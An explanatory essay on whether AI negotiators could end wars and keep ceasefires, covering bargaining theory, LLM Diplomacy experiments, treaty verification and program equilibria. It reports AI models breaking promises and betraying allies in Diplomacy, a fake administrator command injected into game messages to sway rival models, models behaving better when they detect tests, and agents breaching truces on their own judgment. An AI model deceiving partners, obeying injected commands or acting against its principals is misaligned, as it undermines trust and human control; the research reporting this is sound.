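An AI negotiator could not find a stable division where none exists. In the three-party example, three AI negotiators would go through the same offers and counter-offers as three delegations, only faster. An AI could still be of some use by showing that no stable division exists and calculating how much a donor would have to add to make one possible.

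Stability is also easier to check in an experiment than in a war. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), in which AI agents pooled their abilities to answer questions, checks at the end of each trial whether any single agent would rather join a different coalition. A peace also has to withstand pairs and larger groups of belligerents acting together, and these belligerents may be hiding what they could win.

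Faster negotiation does not solve the commitment problem either, because B has the same reason to distrust A whether the talks took ten days or ten seconds.

### Secrets that block a deal at any speed

Private information can prevent a deal even when both sides would gain from it and have unlimited time to negotiate. Suppose B holds a fuel depot that A wants to buy during a truce. The depot is worth either 20 or 100 to A, and either 0 or 80 to B. Each side knows its own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A sale would benefit both sides unless the depot is worth 20 to A and 80 to B.

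For all three sales to go through, the price must be at most 20 when the depot is worth 20 to A and 0 to B, and at least 80 when it is worth 100 to A and 80 to B. Let p be the price in the third case, when the depot is worth 100 to A and 0 to B.

- If the depot is worth 100 to A, A could claim that it is worth only 20. A would then get to buy only half the time, but at a price of 20 or less, so lying would gain it at least 40 on average. Honesty gains A at most (20 + 100 − p)/2. A therefore tells the truth only if p is 40 or less.
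- If the depot is worth 0 to B, B could claim that it is worth 80. B would then sell only half the time, but for at least 80, which again averages at least 40. Honesty gains B at most (20 + p)/2, so B tells the truth only if p is 60 or more.

No price is both below 40 and above 60, so any procedure will prevent some sales that would have helped both sides. An outsider could fix this by contributing 20, so that A pays 40 and B receives 60.

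Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983 for a buyer and a seller whose values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. No procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial sale unless an outsider adds money or the rules push someone into a deal that loses money on average. The theorem also applies to procedures that software runs at a million offers a second, because an AI negotiator working for A has the same reason to understate the depot's value as A's diplomats do.

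### How war differs from a sale

The theorem doesn't apply directly to war, because two belligerents know that some division would leave both better off than fighting, whereas a buyer and seller may not know whether any sale would benefit them both. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay used the same branch of mathematics to work out when some procedure could rule out war between two states. Their model also lets either state walk away after seeing the final terms, since no court can enforce a deal.

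Fey and Ramsay find that a mediator may be able to prevent war if the states are unsure only about each other's losses from fighting. Suppose everyone knows that A would win a war with probability 0.6. A mediator can propose that A get 0.6 of the prize and B 0.4. War would give each side the same average share minus its losses, so both should accept, whatever those losses are. But a government willing to suffer heavy losses gets no more than it would if it were desperate for peace. If a procedure rewards resolve, less resolved governments will pretend to be more resolved, and Fey and Ramsay show that some risk of war then returns.

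Secrets about military strength are a worse obstacle to peace. Suppose each side is equally likely to have a good army or a poor one. Evenly matched armies each win half the time, and a good army beats a poor one with probability 0.8, so a government with a good army expects to win with probability 0.65. If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, that government refuses any share below 0.55. A procedure that always prevented war would have to give a government with a poor army just as much on average, because otherwise it would claim to have a good one. No such procedure can exist here, because two shares of 0.55 add up to more than the whole prize. If each side would lose 0.15 by fighting, equal shares would be enough to prevent war.

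In the first case, an outside payment of 0.1 would also close the gap. A settlement that wastes part of the prize would not help. Fey and Ramsay (2009) found this in *Mechanism design goes to war* when they dropped the requirement that a settlement use the whole prize.

Automated forces could make this problem more common. A government that loses drones instead of soldiers may consider its losses smaller, and its rivals will find the quality of its software harder to judge than the number of its tanks. However, the result is only that some risk of war remains, and that risk may be small. It also assumes that governments can lie to whoever runs the procedure. Two belligerents could in principle let a program inspect their forces directly and publish only its estimate of who would win. They would have to trust the program with their most valuable secrets, and no belligerent has publicly offered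 to do this.

### Programs that play Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has been the main test of machine negotiation among several powers. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They talk, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and their promises are not binding.

Early programs for playing the game Diplomacy gained little from negotiating. An annual contest for negotiating agents included the game in 2017 and 2018, and *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, by Dave de Jonge and colleagues, reports that no entry did significantly better than a program that played without negotiating. Part of the difficulty is working out what an offer is worth. If France promises to help Germany take a province, the value of that help depends on what the other five powers order in the same turn. Bachrach and Kramár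 (2022), whose programs could penalise broken promises, also point to how closely the players depend on one another and to the immense number of possible moves.

Meta's Cicero, introduced in November 2022, was the breakthrough in AI play of the board game Diplomacy. It combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is weaker evidence of diplomatic skill than it seems. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and less through communication. Meta had also trained it extensively on games between people, and no comparable record of belligerents' secret offers exists.

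Duffy and colleagues built software that lets language models play the board game Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves. Larger models generally scored higher, but the game rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid.

The researchers also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, using another language model to pick out the promises and check them against the next set of orders. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The models mostly kept promises to stay out of another power's way, but broke at least 60% of their promises to support it or join its attacks. When the researchers repeated the checks, the judges agreed only moderately. The study has no human comparison, and people lie in Diplomacy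 too, so the figures don't show that AI ambassadors would be less reliable than human ones.

Exchanging messages may have held back OpenAI's o3, the best player. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 when players could send messages, but did clearly better than Kimi K2 when they could not. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as it grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. A government at war might see this reluctance as a defect, but it could help a peace last.

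Other Diplomacy studies try to separate negotiating from playing. Before its tests with several agents, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) checks whether a model can play at all by having it play France against six passive neighbours with negotiation switched off. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that much of this research concentrates on who wins and neglects what the players say to each other. This is a serious gap for wartime negotiation, because a belligerent able to win a war may still not know how to negotiate an end to one.

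### Five parties and a hidden spoiler

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a peace conference. Five AI agents negotiated projects covering five issues with four options each. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum it should insist on. They took turns proposing a complete package, and a deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent was secretly trying to prevent any agreement, but in every game the other four could pass a deal that met all their minimums.

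Each model played 200 games in the main setting, with copies of itself in all five roles. "Reasoning" means the model works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
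| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

A high rate of agreement can be a bad sign. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning almost always reached a deal, but in two thirds of its deals at least one party accepted terms it should have refused. DeepSeek V4 Flash did well both at reaching deals and at refusing bad terms.

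Gemini and Grok with reasoning failed to reach a deal more than half the time, mostly because they bargained hard. Two of the honest agents were told to hold out for more than their minimum, and they rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the offers that met it. In round eight of fifteen, one agent reasoned that it was far too early to settle. The deals these models did reach took more than 12 rounds on average. Others assumed that the spoiler's opposition had defeated a deal that could still have passed.

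The researchers then had the agents rate one another after each game and carry the ratings into the next. By the fifth game, the agents gave the spoiler the lowest rating in at least 82.5% of assessments. The ratings did not significantly increase the number of agreements until the agents also received instructions on how to use them. With those instructions, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points over games without ratings, while Gemini's rose less.

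These are small, inexpensive models, and larger ones might do better. But the voting rule made the task easier than ending a war. If all five parties had had a veto, the spoiler could have blocked every deal, no matter how quickly the others identified it.

### Two-party bargaining in business

AI negotiators do far better with one opponent and no spoiler. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who did not. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time. These experiments differ from the five-party games in too many ways to isolate the effect of extra parties, but the contrast suggests that success in commercial bargaining is poor evidence of how AI negotiators would perform at a peace conference.

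Even with two parties, the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical ideal. Liang and Xu assumed that each round of delay lowered a deal's value, so the extra rounds reduced the two sides' gains by 21% to 34% of the maximum possible. Part of the delay was useful, because the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and reached more efficient deals.

The division of the gains depended heavily on the instructions. Each side's patience, which both agents knew, explained 90% of the variation that the experiment deliberately produced in the division. A government could therefore try to get better terms by telling its negotiator to act as if it had plenty of time. If every belligerent did this, the talks might lose much of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

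How the two sides split the gains also depended on who supplied the model. When both used models from the same company, buyers kept an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A belligerent that bought its AI negotiator abroad would have good reason to test it for such a bias, and its enemy could buy and test the same model.

Researchers also study such instructions through contests. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes one in which people wrote and repeatedly refined instructions for AI negotiators. Liang and Xu cite a contest with 182,812 negotiations. A sample that large makes the results more precise, but it doesn't show whether findings from business deals apply to war. *TradeWar* (2026), which presents a test of trade negotiation between AI agents, describes its scope as "non-predictive" and warns that better methods of persuasion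 could be misused in diplomacy.

### Who authorises the terms

A government has to decide in advance what its AI negotiator may accept. This is easiest for small, reversible deals. A commander could authorise halts of up to six hours in one sector, and the software could agree to such halts all night without asking again. If it agreed to one by mistake, the commander would lose at most six hours. Nobody could responsibly give the same kind of permission for a border or a change of government, because the terms interact in ways that no list of limits can anticipate.

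International law is written for human representatives. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind their states because of the office they hold. Others usually need "full powers", defined as a document naming a person or persons. A minister could presumably adopt a program's acceptance as their own act, but no well-known case has tested this. The convention covers only treaties between states, so it would not govern a truce with a group like Sudan's Rapid Support Forces.

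Larger deals also need approval at home, which software cannot speed up much. Colombia's government and the FARC rebels signed a peace agreement in September 2016 after about four years of talks, but voters narrowly rejected it six days later. The two sides signed a revised version in November, and Congress approved it within a week. An AI negotiator might have drafted the revision in an afternoon, but it could not have persuaded the voters or consented for them.

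Allies can also refuse a settlement. In June 1953, when an armistice in Korea was close, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the terms and released more than 25,000 prisoners whose fate was a central issue in the talks. The United States won his reluctant cooperation with promises that included a defence treaty, but South Korea never signed the armistice. If each ally had had its own AI negotiator, the programs could have compared positions earlier, but the United States would still have had to offer Rhee the treaty.

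These delays can be useful. Robert Putnam's work on "two-level games" (1988) describes leaders who bargain abroad and at home at the same time. A negotiator whose parliament would reject a weak deal can credibly demand a better one, an argument that a negotiator with full authority to accept can't make.

### Deception and broken mandates

Deceiving an AI negotiator may be easier than deceiving an experienced diplomat, and the same trick could work on every copy of the model. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in the board game Diplomacy in which all the other powers treated Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one negotiation phase to persuade them otherwise. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. In another version, Turkey's messages contained a fake administrator command telling the recipient to obey.

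The researchers report success rates of 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies. In their chart caption, however, they describe the command's success rate as similar to that of the best ordinary method, and say the command shifted allegiance much more. Every target was a copy of Mistral Small, a small model with no instructions to resist, so the figures show a weakness worth testing for but don't measure the chance of fooling a government's system.

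The Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state obtained that consent by fraud. This provision would be hard to use in wartime. The deceived state would have to prove that a message had manipulated its software, while its enemy would say the state regretted the deal. If it withdrew, other belligerents might trust its next AI negotiator less.

AI negotiators might also agree to terms beyond their mandate. Under the convention, a state can generally escape a treaty because its representative exceeded a specific limit only if it had told the other states about that limit beforehand. If courts applied the same rule to software, a government would have to disclose its software's limits to avoid being bound when the software exceeded them. But an enemy that knows the lowest offer the software may accept will offer exactly that. A government could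 publish some limits, such as the subjects the software may negotiate and the maximum length of any truce, while keeping the lowest offer it would accept secret. That would protect it from an unauthorised border treaty but not from a bad bargain within the published limits.

A second program could check every deal before it takes effect. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, because the weakest group in their study accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Such a check is simple when profit is the only aim. In peace talks, someone would first have to decide how to weigh the return of prisoners against control of a hill, and ministers in the same cabinet might disagree.

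### Pilots, proposals and commercial use

Publicly known uses of AI in peacemaking leave the decisions to people. In a pilot in June 2020, during the war in Yemen, the UN envoy's office consulted more than 500 Yemenis online, using software that grouped and analysed their answers. The software gave the mediators information about public opinion but did not bargain with the belligerents.

The CSIS Futures Lab built an experimental tool from hundreds of peace treaties and news reports to look for common ground between Russia and Ukraine. Neither government is known to have used it in the talks. The Belfer Center's digital stand-ins for foreign leaders are also a way to prepare for a negotiation. A stand-in built from public speeches can help a diplomat rehearse, but it may have learned only the positions the leader wanted people to hear.

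The experimental evidence for AI mediation is stronger among citizens than among enemies. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and other institutions published a study of a language model that drafted joint statements for groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not. Unlike belligerents, they commanded no armies and lost nothing if others later ignored the statement.

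AI negotiators with the power to bind belligerents have been proposed, but no belligerent has publicly given one that authority. Businesses have gone further. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that in a demonstration by Anthropic, AI agents traded employees' real belongings without a person approving each deal. Companies often limit such systems with spending rules and human sign-off, and Walmart can sue a supplier that breaks its contract.

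## Keeping an agreement when forces run on software

No court can hold belligerents to a deal, so a ceasefire lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. The commitment problem arises when the parties foresee that one of them will come to prefer breaking it.

### How a software update can undo a deal

Fearon and Powell trace commitment problems to shifts in power. Suppose A and B dispute the port's revenue for the next ten months, at 1 a month. They are evenly matched, and a war would cost each side a tenth of the revenue at stake. If they fight now, each can expect 0.4 a month, or 4 in total, compared with 5 if they split the revenue equally.

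Suppose that in a month A will install targeting software that raises its chance of winning to 0.9. From then on A could expect 0.8 a month from war, so it would accept nothing less, and B could get at most 0.2 a month. Even if A handed over all of the first month's revenue, B would end up with only 2.8 over the ten months. B would do better to attack now, which gives it an expected 4. A would promise equal shares for all ten months to prevent the attack, but B knows that A could get more by breaking the promise once the software was running.

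Governments also fear their rivals' new tanks and missiles, but those take years to build and are usually visible in advance. A software update can reach thousands of drones overnight, so a government may attack because it fears an update that does not exist. Being able to copy its rival's software within weeks would not help much, because the rival would then have more reason to use its advantage before losing it.

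### Stopping forces that are already fighting

Suppose A, B and C agree at noon that all firing near the port will stop at six. Their commanders have to turn the agreement into instructions for software. A strike drone can simply be ordered to stop firing, but a ship's missile defence has to keep firing at incoming missiles, and a launcher that automatically hits back at an attacker could be classed with either. If the three sides draw the line in different places, each will see violations in acts that the others consider permitted.

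Past armistices allowed time for the ceasefire order to reach the troops. The November 1918 armistice on the Western Front took effect about six hours after signing, and the Korean armistice after twelve. Most automated units could receive the order in seconds, but any unit that missed it could keep fighting and break the truce. If one side has 500 weapons in the field and each independently has a 99% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all of them receive it is about 0.7%.

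A weapon should not obey every stop order, since an enemy would gain much by faking one. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War as a trick and held out until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him. Digital signatures let a weapon check who sent an order, but a drone with a damaged receiver or an expired key will miss or reject a real order and keep fighting, as Onoda did.

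Jamming can make a ceasefire harder to carry out. If side B jams side A's radio links to protect itself from A's drones, it also blocks A's order to stop. Neither side wants to switch off its jammers first. They could leave one frequency clear for stop orders, with monitors listening for misuse. They could also wait for drones already in the air to run out of fuel or battery, and the agreement could excuse hits by weapons launched before the deadline. Sea mines can stay active for months, too long to wait out, so their owner would have to reveal where they are.

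Another option is to reverse the default, so that each weapon could fire only while it held a permission less than, say, six hours old. Few commanders would accept this mid-campaign, because the enemy could disable their weapons by jamming new permissions. It is more realistic for weapons near the port during a truce, when a side loses less if they cannot fire.

By the first evening B sees no drones from A. They may be obeying the ceasefire or just recharging. In eastern Ukraine, blame was hard to assign even though people fired most of the weapons. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe kept civilian monitors there from 2014 to 2022, and in 2017 they recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations. Their reports usually gave the place and number of explosions but not who fired, and jamming often interfered with the monitors' own drones.

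On the third day a drone hits B's fuel store. A may have ordered the strike, the drone may have been faulty and followed old instructions, or C may have launched the drone from A's side of the line. Maas and Olasunkanmi add another possibility in *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. An agent may break an agreement without orders because it judges that the breach will benefit its government. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a breach the government had ordered, and might assume that it had. A government that meant to keep the agreement could then find that hard to prove.

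### Accidents during a truce

Suppose each side's systems have a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of accidentally breaking the truce on any given day, independently of the other sides and of earlier days. The chance that one side gets through 30 days without an accident is 0.995 to the power of 30, or about 86%. The chance that every side does so is about 74% with two sides and about 41% with six.

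| Sides in the truce | No accidents in 30 days | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 41% | 77% | 94% |
| 10 | 22% | 56% | 81% |

A six-party truce that ends at the first shot will probably fail within a month, even if every party is honest. Forgiving up to two accidents raises its chance of surviving the month from 41% to 94%. A longer truce must tolerate more accidents, since even two parties have less than a 3% chance of going a year without one.

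A side could exploit this by attacking on purpose and calling it an accident. If the truce allows two accidents per side, six sides could make twelve deliberate attacks between them without penalty. If it allows two in total, a party that wants the war to resume can use up the allowance by itself. Monitors could treat two or more accidents by one side in 30 days as suspicious, because an honest side has only a 1% chance of having that many. But with six honest sides, there is a 6% chance that at least one of them does and is wrongly blamed.

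The parties could avoid arguing about intent by imposing a fixed penalty for every violation, such as compensation or the surrender of a launcher. If a deliberate strike is worth 5 to the attacker and the penalty is 6, the attacker loses by cheating. An honest side would expect penalties of 0.9 over 30 days for its accidents, which it may accept to keep the truce. The law on state responsibility is similar. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that a state's intention is in principle irrelevant under that law. The scheme fails against a strike valuable enough to win the war, because the attacker may never face the penalty. It also gives C a new reason to frame A.

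The result also depends on the assumption that each side's faults are independent. If all six sides bought the same software and its faults always appeared everywhere on the same day, the chance of a month without an accident would be 86%, the same as for one side. But when a fault did appear, all six forces would open fire together. Automatic retaliation would be worse still, because one side's accident would cause the next side's attack.

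### Checking a promise about software

Suppose the parties also promise that their drones will not choose their own targets within 20 kilometres of the port. This would be hard for an inspector to check. An operator can change the setting in seconds, before or after a visit. A cannot show B the code without helping B's engineers to deceive or jam A's drones. The drones may also not run the version that the inspector reads. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. A drone's software could similarly recognise an inspection and obey the limit only while it lasted.

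Logs are the simplest aid to keeping an agreement. Each weapon could record when it fired, which target it selected and whether a person approved. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly exchanged recordings of flight data from missile tests. But a drone's log can reveal its owner's tactics, and the owner can edit the log.

A sealed record partly addresses both problems. Every midnight, A runs its logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that changes if even one character of the file does. A gives the string to a monitor but keeps the logs secret. If B complains about a strike on day 12, A gives the monitor that day's log, and the monitor hashes it again. A matching string shows that A has not altered the log since sending the string, though the log may have been false from the start or left out some drones. If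 A refuses to open the log, the two sides can agree in advance to treat that as a violation.

Hardware checks aim at the difference between the inspected software and the running software. A chip can refuse to load software without an approved signature, and it can issue a signed statement of what it has loaded. The most detailed plans concern data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check rules on large-scale AI:

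- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

A working paper that had not gone through formal peer review concludes that states could eventually verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It also concludes that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until engineers solve a list of open problems. A monitor could fit sensors to a few large data centres, but not to thousands of drones with cheap minicomputers like the one found in Zaporizhzhia. Training software to recognise a truck also probably takes far less computing power than the paper's methods are meant to detect.

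Checking compliance is also harder when the other side has the resources to defeat the checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to do so. A belligerent that expected to win a war by cheating would have a similar motive to spend heavily, although a small armed group would not have the money.

Automation could make whistleblowers and interviews less effective, though they seem the best choice for a truce that has to start next week because they need no new technology. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that AI agents would be less likely than people to leak evidence of a violation, and would not fear prosecution or lost careers. A secret attack that once needed fifty officers might need three, leaving fewer people to interview.

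Limits on visible equipment can be checked without inspecting the software. The parties could ban launchers within range of the port, store large drones where satellites can watch them, or cap the number of control vehicles. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 dealt with a similar problem. Outsiders could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying several. Belligerents could likewise count every drone of a type that has flown with automatic targeting as an automatic weapon, whatever its current setting.

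This seems the most practical method for ships, radars and heavy launchers. It works badly for small drones, as Ukraine showed when it launched them from lorries near Russian air bases. Sealed records could help monitors investigate such an attack, but would not prevent one.

### Programs that read each other

Software may make promises harder to check, but it may also make new kinds of promise possible, because a program can read another program's code in a way that no one can read an enemy general's mind. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperation but are each tempted to cheat. In a version about a truce, A and B each choose whether to hold fire. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

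| | B holds fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by attacking than by not attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both attack and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if neither had attacked.

Now suppose each side submits a program that makes the choice and can read the other side's program. Both submit the same one, which holds fire if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The two texts match, so both sides hold fire and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a difference and attacks, which leaves A with at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the truce holds without a court or a second round to retaliate in.

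The same trick works for more than two players. Each player submits a program that carries out the agreed plan if all the programs have the same text, and otherwise punishes the player whose text differs. This can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure with all the others working against it.

That result protects against one party changing its program alone, but not against two changing theirs together. At the port, A and B can still jointly submit different programs and expel C, whose program will detect the change but cannot defeat the pair. Programs that read each other also allow many different deals, including very unequal ones, and it is also an equilibrium for two programs to always attack.

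Requiring programs' texts to match exactly is also fragile, because one extra space in either side's program would start a war. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's solutions "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' code and respond to what it does. These programs treat opponents that behave alike the same way, even if the opponents' code differs.

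Running the opponent's code creates a loop, since A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that holds fire with a small probability, say 5%, without running the opponent's program, and otherwise runs it and copies the result. The chain then ends after 20 steps on average. With three parties, however, each program has to run two others. If each independently stops with a probability of 5%, every run leads to 1.9 more on average, and the calculation may never end. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes programs that do stop with more than two players.

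The programs in that paper can also disclose private information on condition that the others' programs meet certain requirements. For example, A might reveal the strength of its forces only to a party whose program would respond by cooperating. This could help with the secrets that blocked a deal in the bargaining examples, but only if the information is true, and a program cannot check that by inspecting A's army.

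The larger problem is that the program a party submits may not control its weapons. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out their choices. At the port, B can read a file that A has submitted, but B still has to believe that the file controls A's drones. A also has to be willing to show the file. The parties could submit a short program that covers only the truce and keep their targeting code secret. This would resolve A's reluctance to share the file, but make it harder for B to believe that the file controls the drones.

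### Racing to commit first

Since many unequal deals can hold, each party wants to commit to the one it likes best before the others commit to theirs. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw theirs away at the same moment, they crash.

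Suppose A sets its automated forces to fight any settlement that gives it less than 60% of the port, and B does the same before hearing of A's move. Their demands add up to 120%, and neither side can back down. Such a clash is more likely with more parties. If each has a 10% chance of locking in an impossible demand before the talks begin, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two parties and 47% with six.

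Two AI systems can come into conflict even if neither is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, each commits to punishing bullies, but they define a fair share differently, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. He presented the argument as tentative. It assumes that parties respond only to consequences and so give in to threats that can't be withdrawn, but governments often resist such threats out of pride or to discourage future ones.

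Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, suggested in reply that a party can resist an unfair demand without always refusing it. Suppose you and another party are dividing 10, and you consider 5 fair. If the other party insists on 6, you accept with a probability slightly below five in six, and if you refuse, you both get nothing. The other party then gets less than 5 on average, so it doesn't gain by demanding more, and a small disagreement about fairness usually still ends in a deal. Wei Dai, who has worked on the theory since 2009, objected that he does not know how to extend this reasoning beyond this game. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic problem remains.

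A more practical remedy is a waiting period before announced commitments bind, so that parties can withdraw clashing demands. Other researchers try to make clashes less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses agreements that leave every party at least as well off as before, such as replacing a destructive fight over incompatible demands with a milder contest. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who give conditions under which all parties would choose the same agreement and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The agenda aims to relax those conditions or understand them better, and warns that a party that waits too long may lose the chance to make such an agreement.

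All of this is still theory. Governments have good reasons to keep a switch that can call off an automatic threat. The switch weakens the threat, but it also gives both sides a way to avoid a clash.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose building the commitment into the AI agents. An agent would obey its government except where an order would break a particular treaty. Before acting, it would find the provisions that might apply, work out what they mean in the circumstances and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk was above a level the parties had set.

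At the port, a planning system might receive an order to strike a truck 15 kilometres away. It would check the order against the 20-kilometre rule, find no exception that applies and reject it. The treaty could be far more detailed than people could remember, with separate rules for each pier or base. If the approach worked, inspectors would also need less access to secret sites. A drone could not check a treaty in the last seconds of an attack, so the software that plans strikes and sets the drone's limits would have to do it.

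Reliability is probably a greater obstacle than legal skill. According to the article, AI-written submissions to a leading student contest in international law in 2025 earned average to superior marks, though judges found their analysis weaker than their organisation. But when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models how they had identified a rule of customary law, the models could describe the correct method but had not used it. Models have also behaved better when they detected that they were being tested, as the Volkswagen software did. The article accepts that today's agents are too brittle for the job.

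Treaty-following AI would reduce the number of officials an enemy has to trust, but the parties would still have to verify that their rivals' agents follow the treaty, including after every update. The article suggests checking that nobody has modified the model, or having agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their decisions. However, a front-line system under jamming could not rely on a connection, and a government could keep a second, unrestricted system in reserve.

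More parties and more agents add further difficulties. Each government will want an agent that favours its own reading of vague rules, so A's agent may permit a strike that B's agent classes as a breach. A tribunal could settle such disputes, but not before the next strike. Inside one army, one agent may find a target, a second may assign a drone and a third may release it, and each may conclude that its own step is legal. If B has already broken the truce, A's agent must also decide whether the breach releases A from its obligations, which again raises the question of whether the shot was an accident. The article also allows for agents that follow a text that is not legally binding, and a truce with armed groups could take that form.

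### Punishing broken promises

Where nobody can prevent cheating, the parties may be able to make it unprofitable. *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, by Bachrach, Kramár and others at Google's laboratory DeepMind, describes the best-known experiment with AI agents. In 2022, the researchers let agents playing the game agree on contracts about their next moves. The agents simulated how the game might unfold under different contracts and chose ones that benefited both sides. Agents that could negotiate and always kept their word did significantly better than agents that could not negotiate.

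The researchers then introduced agents that broke contracts. The simplest kind agreed to a contract and then ignored it. A cleverer kind assumed its partner would comply, planned its move to exploit that, and beat the honest agents overwhelmingly.

The researchers tried two defences against cheating. Some agents stopped talking to anyone who had broken a contract with them, while others went further and tried to reduce the offender's chances for the rest of the game. Both defences reduced the gains from cheating, but the second worked better. When the researchers trained a new cheating agent over many games against the agents that punished offenders, it kept more than 99.7% of its contracts.

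The remaining breaches are worrying for a truce because the trained cheat struck late in the game, when it had a lot to gain and its victim could do little in return. It finished with a slight advantage. A belligerent could likewise honour hundreds of small ceasefires and then break an important one. Punishing a breach also sets back the agent that does it, so agents may gradually stop doing it, and DeepMind warns that cooperation could then erode. With six belligerents, each has reason to hope that one of the others will do the punishing. The researchers suggest reputations that last from one game to the next, though ratings alone did little for the agents in the later experiment by Sarker and colleagues.

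Training an AI agent to be honest has not reliably made it keep agreements. Meta said it had trained Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, to be largely honest. But *AI Deception* (2023) examined records of Cicero's games and found that it broke deals and betrayed allies once they no longer helped it win. Other researchers are trying to detect deception before it does damage, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) attempts this for offers made in Diplomacy.

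Punishment works well in the board game Diplomacy partly because everyone can see who broke a contract. But at the port, A, B and C might still be arguing over who sent the drone that hit the fuel store. If B punishes A for an attack that C staged, C has gained from the system meant to keep everyone honest.

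## Crisis channels, rules and pauses that buy time for diplomacy

If a drone hits B's fuel store during the truce at the port, B can retaliate at once or first ask A whether it sent the drone. Asking requires a line that A will answer, and B will wait for the answer only if the delay isn't too dangerous. Governments have set up crisis channels, rules for encounters between their forces and limits on what machines may decide. Researchers have also proposed building pauses into the weapons. These arrangements mainly help when a deal exists but negotiators may not find it in time, and they can't create a stable division where there is none.

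### From the Cuban crisis to the hotline

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a long letter that suggested a way out. The American embassy in Moscow received it at 9:43 in the morning, Washington time, but had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections, so the State Department did not have the last part until about nine that evening. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his own coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

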